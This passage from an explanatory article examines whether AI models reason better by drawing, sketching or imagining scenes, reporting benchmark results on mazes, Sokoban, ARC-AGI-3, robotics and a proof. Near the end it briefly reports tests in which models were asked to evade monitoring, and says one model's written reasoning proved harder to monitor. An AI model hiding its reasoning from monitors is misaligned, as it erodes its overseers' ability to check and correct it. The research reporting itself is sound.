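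Yu and colleagues also trained a small model to make these decisions. It earns 1 point for a correct answer, loses 0.1 for each camera movement, and loses 0.5 if it skips imagining and answers wrongly. Without the penalty for skipping wrongly, the model skipped too often, and accuracy fell from 77.3% to 62.7%. With the penalty, it called the video model on 92% of questions, so it learned mostly to shorten its imagining rather than skip it.

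### Several rough sketches instead of one finished picture

Even where drawing helps, the picture may not need to be finished. Lu and colleagues found that ThinkMorph's maze drawing after eight denoising steps led to the same route as the finished drawing from the same noise in 65.8% of cases. Two finished drawings from different noise led to the same route in 61.2%. Stopping at eight steps therefore changes the route no more often than redrawing from new noise would. This test does not require knowing the correct answers, so researchers can use it to choose the number of steps for a new model.

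Their method spends the savings on more attempts:

1. The model draws an eight-step sketch from fresh noise.
2. The program reads the route from the model's answer or from the video. If a video sketch never reaches the goal, it casts no vote.
3. The program repeats this until one route has three votes or the model has made ten sketches, then picks the route with the most votes.

The table gives accuracy, with the average number of denoising steps in brackets.

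| Method | ThinkMorph, mazes | Wan-R1, video mazes | VideoRLVR, video mazes | Wan-R1, Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One finished picture or video | 71.7% (49) | 74.4% (50) | 64.7% (50) | 79.2% (50) |
| Vote over two to five finished ones | 71.8% (98) | 80.3% (250) | 79.0% (150) | 80.5% (150) |
| One sketch | 68.4% (8) | 70.3% (8) | 58.6% (8) | 74.3% (8) |
| Sketches until three agree | 80.3% (39) | 84.0% (39) | 86.8% (46) | 77.9% (32) |

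Voting works on mazes because correct sketches agree on a route, while wrong ones vary. When ThinkMorph drew ten sketches per maze, at least one was right on 91.5% of the mazes, and the most common route was right on 80.8%. Voting raised accuracy by half a percentage point on the smallest mazes, where one drawing was usually enough, and by 22 points on the largest. When a rough video fails, the ball tends to blur or stall in a corridor, so there is no route to count in the vote. Cutting Wan-R1's steps from 50 to two lowered the share of videos that reached the goal from 80% to 54%, but at least 90% of those that reached it still took the best route.

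Fewer steps don't always mean less time. With three votes, Wan-R1 took 234 seconds per maze instead of 167, because it had to encode the prompt and decode the frames again for each sketch. With only two votes required, it reached the same accuracy in 176 seconds. Compared with making one finished picture, ThinkMorph took about 10% longer with three votes and slightly less time with two. It scored 78.7% with two votes.

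The method fails on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, because the same mistakes recur, and adding votes can't correct a mistake that most of the votes share. About 95% of the sketches showed the box reaching its target, but about a fifth of those broke the rules on the way. If one finished video took a wrong route, another took the same wrong route 55% of the time, compared with 23% on Wan-R1's mazes and 6% on VideoRLVR's. On 14 of the 72 levels, an illegal route received at least three of ten votes.

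Lu and colleagues fixed this with a program that rejects illegal pushes, which raised accuracy to 84.7%. But anyone who can write that program has most of what they need to solve Sokoban by ordinary search. Rule checks will be most useful for problems whose plans are easy to check but hard to find.

### Making each picture cheaper

Training can also reduce the number of denoising steps. *Hyper-Bagel* trains a version of BAGEL to imitate the original in six passes. By the estimate above, a 512-pixel picture would then need 6,144 token passes, about 12 times as many as the text. The paper reports that this version generates pictures about 17 times as fast and edits them 22 times as fast, with no loss on two standard image benchmarks, though neither checks whether a route through a maze is right. The first figure equals 100 passes divided by six, so it probably compares the number of passes,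 not measured times. *Hyper-Bagel* also doubled the speed of text generation by having a small network predict several words ahead and the large one check them together.

Another way to save computation is to leave out fine detail at first. *Spectral-Progressive Thought Flow for Lightweight Multimodal Reasoning* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes SpecFlow, which splits a picture into broad patterns that carry the layout and fine ones that carry texture. It generates the broad patterns first and adds finer ones later, using five denoising steps in all. Each new picture overwrites the last, so the model's memory doesn't fill up during a long chain of reasoning. On the ice-crossing game FrozenLake, SpecFlow scored 87.9% in 1.29 minutes, compared with 87.2% in 6.33 minutes for a version that processed all the detail throughout. (Another table gives 1.73 minutes for what seems to be the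 same setup, which would make SpecFlow 3.7 times faster instead of 4.9.) With only the broad patterns, accuracy fell to 82.4%, so some of the detail matters. Although SpecFlow takes less computation to run, it is still large, combining an eight-billion-parameter language model with a 20-billion-parameter image model.

A model can skip the pixels and generate the features it would have extracted from the picture. *LatentUM* (2026) compares this approach with ThinkMorph on the same maze data. ThinkMorph has to process three versions of every picture in training: the noisy one, the clean one, and the patches for understanding. Its training sequences were four to five times as long as LatentUM's. On the hardest mazes, ThinkMorph scored 43% and LatentUM scored 97%. Since LatentUM is also the smaller model, this is good evidence that representing a maze in pixels wastes computation, though a maze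 has little visual detail that could be lost by using features instead.

Latent visual tokens take even less computation when the model is in use, at four to 16 extra passes, but they can take more in training. In *MentisOculi*, the version of Mirage with latent tokens trained for 30 rounds, compared with 15 for the text-only version, and was no better at Rush Hour.

*UniPath* (2026) keeps its visual thoughts as readable text and uses pictures only to shape the network's internal representation of that text. Replacing the text with generated pictures lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, and replacing it with latent vectors lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. The text version used 24% to 30% less computation per question than either alternative. This saving is much smaller than the estimate for one picture would suggest, because generating a picture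 is only part of the computation needed to answer a question.

### Imagining only during training

If a model can learn from pictures and then answer without them, it doesn't need computation for drawing each time it answers. SelfThinker and the system in *Visual-OPSD* both work this way. In *Visual-OPSD*, too, a student copy of ThinkMorph learns to match a teacher copy that has seen extra pictures, but these come from the training data rather than the model's own drawings. The teacher scores the student's words but writes none itself, which may be why the student's answers stay short.

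The finished student averaged 74.0% on nine benchmarks, taking 10 seconds per question. ThinkMorph averaged 70.6% with its drawings and 69.9% without them, so the student gained 4.1 points over ThinkMorph answering in text. This is a fairer comparison than the 10.3-point gain that Li and colleagues emphasise, which is over a model trained on written solutions. That model started from BAGEL, which had not been trained to reason with pictures.

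When the teacher was given random noise instead of pictures, the student scored 64.2%, worse than before training. The content of the pictures mattered much more here than for SelfThinker, whose noise-trained version scored almost as well as the normal one. Even when the teacher was given real pictures, the student did slightly worse than ThinkMorph on V* and another test of visual detail. In one example, ThinkMorph drew a box around a shark and detected that the edge of the photograph cut off its belly, while the student described the belly as visible.

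### Training and data

Training a model to generate images takes a lot of computation. Deng and colleagues started from an existing language model and trained BAGEL on about 5.1 trillion tokens in its two main stages. About three quarters of the training examples taught it to generate images, and 5% were plain text. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, this training took about 2 × 10²³ operations, or about 16,500 days on a single A100 at the speed assumed earlier.

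BAGEL learned the skills closest to imagination last. It reached 85% of its best score on understanding images after training on 0.18 trillion tokens, and on generating them after 0.68 trillion. Ordinary image editing took 2.64 trillion tokens to reach that level, and edits that require reasoning took 3.61 trillion, 20 times as many as understanding images.

Adapting a trained model takes far less computation. *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026) reports that further training BAGEL to draw and edit images took about 32 days on one A100. The average training example contained 3,362 image tokens and a 171-token text prompt. *ThinkMorph* (2025) needed only about 24,000 solved problems with pictures. A program can produce any number of such pictures for mazes and jigsaws, but for a cluttered kitchen somebody has to film or model what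 happens next.

More computation during answering doesn't replace this training. *ThinkMorph-SSL* reports that when BAGEL was given up to 4,000 tokens to reason in text before answering, its accuracy rose by 8.5 points on one level of tasks and fell by 11 on another. When it also had to draw, its score didn't improve on V* and fell on MMSI, a benchmark of spatial questions about several images.

Whether training saves computation overall depends on how often people use the model. If training ThinkMorph to answer without drawings took 32 days on one chip, or about 2.8 million seconds, and saved 133 seconds per question on a similar chip, the time saved would match the training time after about 21,000 questions. A popular system would answer that many in minutes.

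## What systems in public use show

Released assistants answer far more questions than any experiment includes, but outsiders mostly see only the answers. OpenAI has described models that crop and rotate a user's photograph as they reason, which is closer to looking at an image than to imagining one. Some of the best recent results on spatial tasks came from models that kept track of the scene in text and code.

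### Cropping, generating and drawing by code

OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) introduced o3 and o4-mini as the company's first models to use images within their chain of thought. The models called tools to crop, zoom in on and rotate uploaded pictures. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks o3 to read the writing in a photograph of a notebook. The model finds that the writing is upside down, rotates the photograph, and crops it to read the text. OpenAI has since removed both models from ChatGPT.

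A person might rotate the notebook mentally, but o3 didn't need to because it used a tool to rotate the image itself. A crop in the displayed reasoning also doesn't prove that the model needed the crop. In tests by Yu and colleagues, real crops hardly improved Qwen3-VL 8B's answers. Rotating upside-down handwriting probably helps more, but confirming this would require withholding the rotated image and asking again.

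It is unclear whether OpenAI's newer models work the same way. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, doesn't mention cropping or drafting pictures during reasoning. A model has less need to crop an image if it can find small things in the whole image, and Astra scored 92.7% without tools on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding small targets in screenshots, compared with 76.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

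According to OpenAI's guide for developers, the company's main models make new pictures by calling an image generation tool, which selects a GPT Image model. Aw and colleagues criticised this arrangement. The tool makes visual thoughts possible, but a model may not ask for a picture when it is stuck on a puzzle, and two Qwen models rarely did when they had the choice. The image versions of Gemini drew intermediate pictures in *MentisOculi*, but researchers were testing their ability to do so. Such tests show little about what Google's or Anthropic's assistants do when nobody asks them to draw.

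Drawing by code is easier to study because the drawing is text. In an informal test, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, the programmer Willison (2026) compared how four OpenAI models drew a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG at three levels of reasoning effort. All twelve drawings had a recognisable pelican and bicycle. GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost 11.55 cents at the lowest level and 88.71 cents at the highest, or roughly 2,900 and 22,000 tokens at its price of $40 per million output tokens.

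With the extra tokens, the model added layered feathers and a trailing red scarf, but the riding pose was already clear in the cheaper drawing. Arranging the parts, the main thing to imagine here, apparently took the least effort. The costs don't show how much of the text was reasoning and how much was drawing code, or whether seeing a rendered draft would have helped the model. Willison has also used the pelican for long enough that similar drawings may be in the training data.

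### Sketching and revising a design

Design is a harder test of imagination because there is no correct scene to reproduce. A model would have to sketch several possibilities, judge them, and revise the promising ones.

*OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes a partial example. Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm, paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge to copy, so the model did not have to come up with the idea itself. Williams found the results "astonishingly good" by the fifth attempt. Astra may have improved by judging its earlier paintings, or it may just have got better at handling the brush.

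OpenAI has also shown Astra's three-dimensional models of a house, a circuit board and a car transmission. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, Astra scored 95.9%, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's internal design tasks, the scores were much closer, at 50.0% and 47.4%. The transmission model is evidence that Astra can keep many parts in a workable arrangement, but it doesn't show whether Astra considered other arrangements first.

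None of these examples is a controlled test of whether sketching gives a model better ideas. Such a test could, for example, ask one model to design a chair that fits a narrow hallway, using the same amount of computation in each of three conditions. In the first, the model would sketch designs and revise them. In the second, it would describe and revise them in words. In the third, it would produce as many finished designs as it could and pick the best. The third condition is needed because extra attempts help even without sketching. People who didn't know which condition each chair came from would rate the chairs for originality and usefulness.

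Studies of people who design with an image generator can't replace this test, because the person may supply the idea or spot the flaw. Finke's experiments on human invention also lacked a group that worked only in words.

### Games tracked in text and code

The evidence about how GPT-6 Astra plays unfamiliar games is much better. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, includes some of the notes Astra wrote as it played.

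Astra wrote these notes in a shorthand it invented. One of them, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn and the player's position, load and direction. Another, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms. Astra is simulating the scene without rendering it, as in the list of coordinates for the holes in the folded sheet.

In the standard test, Astra had to choose what to preserve in its notes as the game went on. Its later play therefore depended on the notes, whereas we often can't say that a model's answer depends on its written chain of thought. But the notes only show what Astra remembered from one request to the next. While choosing a move, it could have represented the board in some other way and then written down the result.

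ARC Prize also tested Astra with a setup that kept its earlier reasoning, which the testers couldn't read, and compressed long conversations so they would fit.

| Reasoning effort | Visible notes | Earlier reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

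Astra gained more than 60 points from the second setup even with reasoning effort set to none, so much of the gain probably came from having a fuller record of the game, whatever its form. The hidden reasoning might still contain something like a picture.

With maximum effort and its earlier reasoning preserved, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. This suggests that it often worked out what a move would do instead of trying it. (The comparison slightly favours Astra, because the people had no scratch pad.)

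In a third setup, Astra could write and run code. For a maze-like game with guards, it began with a program that found routes, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved. Another program compared its predictions with what happened. Together these programs formed a world model that Astra could correct whenever a prediction failed. The method suits these games well because their rules, as ARC Prize points out, are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike conditions in real kitchens and building sites.

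### A humanoid robot

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, describes a messier test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model practised in five scenes and was then tested in ten new ones, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. During the test, it could use only the notes and code it had written from practice.

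GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

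Astra carried what it learned during practice into the test as text, so it didn't need a store of remembered pictures. But the tasks may not have required much imagination. A robot with a camera can move its hand a little, look again and correct the error, and an abacus shows the result of each move. The laundry task seems to need more imagination, since it is hard to predict how cloth will fold. But cloth is also hard to pick up, and the score doesn't show which problem made the models fail.

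The results also depend on how much of the movement a model has to control. In Anthropic's tests on robots, language models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. With such a controller, a model can direct where the robot walks without having to predict how each leg will affect its balance.

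Williams reports that GPT-6 Astra can specify the exact positions a gripper should move to, and that it briefly led the robot-control benchmark RoboDojo, ahead of specialised robotics models. However, it paused for seconds at a time to work out its next movement, which is too slow for most robot work. V-JEPA 2 was slow too, so the delay doesn't count particularly against reasoning in words. With pauses this long, a successful robot may have had time for a lot of internal simulation or for ordinary written calculation, and we can't tell which from its movement alone.

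### A proof about four-dimensional spheres

In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding an exotic sphere, a space that can be matched continuously, but not smoothly, with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function *y* = *x*³, which matches each point on one line with a point on another. The function and its inverse, the cube root, are both continuous, but the cube root has a vertical tangent at zero, so the match isn't smooth in both directions.

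One bad match proves little, because *y* = *x* is a good match between the same two lines. Showing that a sphere is exotic requires ruling out every possible smooth match. Mathematicians do this with an invariant, something that must be the same for any two equivalent spaces. Similarly, we can count holes to tell that a sheet with four holes can't be stretched into one with three, without picturing any attempt.

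The model produced two proofs. One uses Khovanov homology, an invariant that comes from the study of knots and links. The other counts objects called monopoles, and a computer has checked it in the proof language Lean. The checked proof consists entirely of symbols, so verifying it requires no pictures. This is good evidence that a statement about shapes can be proved without images. It provides little evidence about how the model found the proof, since people also leave their sketches out of finished proofs.

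Pictures may have contributed at an earlier stage. Morrison (2026) writes in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that the first proof follows a research programme Morrison helped develop. The proof uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. Their paper explains the idea with a drawing of surfaces that pass through a four-dimensional space and meet the boundaries of small balls. If such drawings helped the three mathematicians find their definitions, the model benefited from human imagery even if it used none of its own.

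### What outsiders can't see

A record of the model's reasoning would help settle how it found the proof. OpenAI did publish shortened chains of thought for two results that GPT-6 Astra found about the gaps between prime numbers. For a geometric proof, a complete record would show whether the model drew anything, but not whether the network had represented the shapes in its hidden layers.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. In tests that asked models to evade monitoring, OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The company says this is partly because Astra can solve problems in fewer written steps. If a model solves a spatial problem in one line, it may have found a shortcut, remembered a similar problem, or done the spatial work internally.

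Researchers can study this in an open model by changing its internal state, as in the experiment described earlier on how Qwen3-VL-32B solves written rotation puzzles. Outsiders can't run the same experiment on Astra because OpenAI hasn't released its weights.
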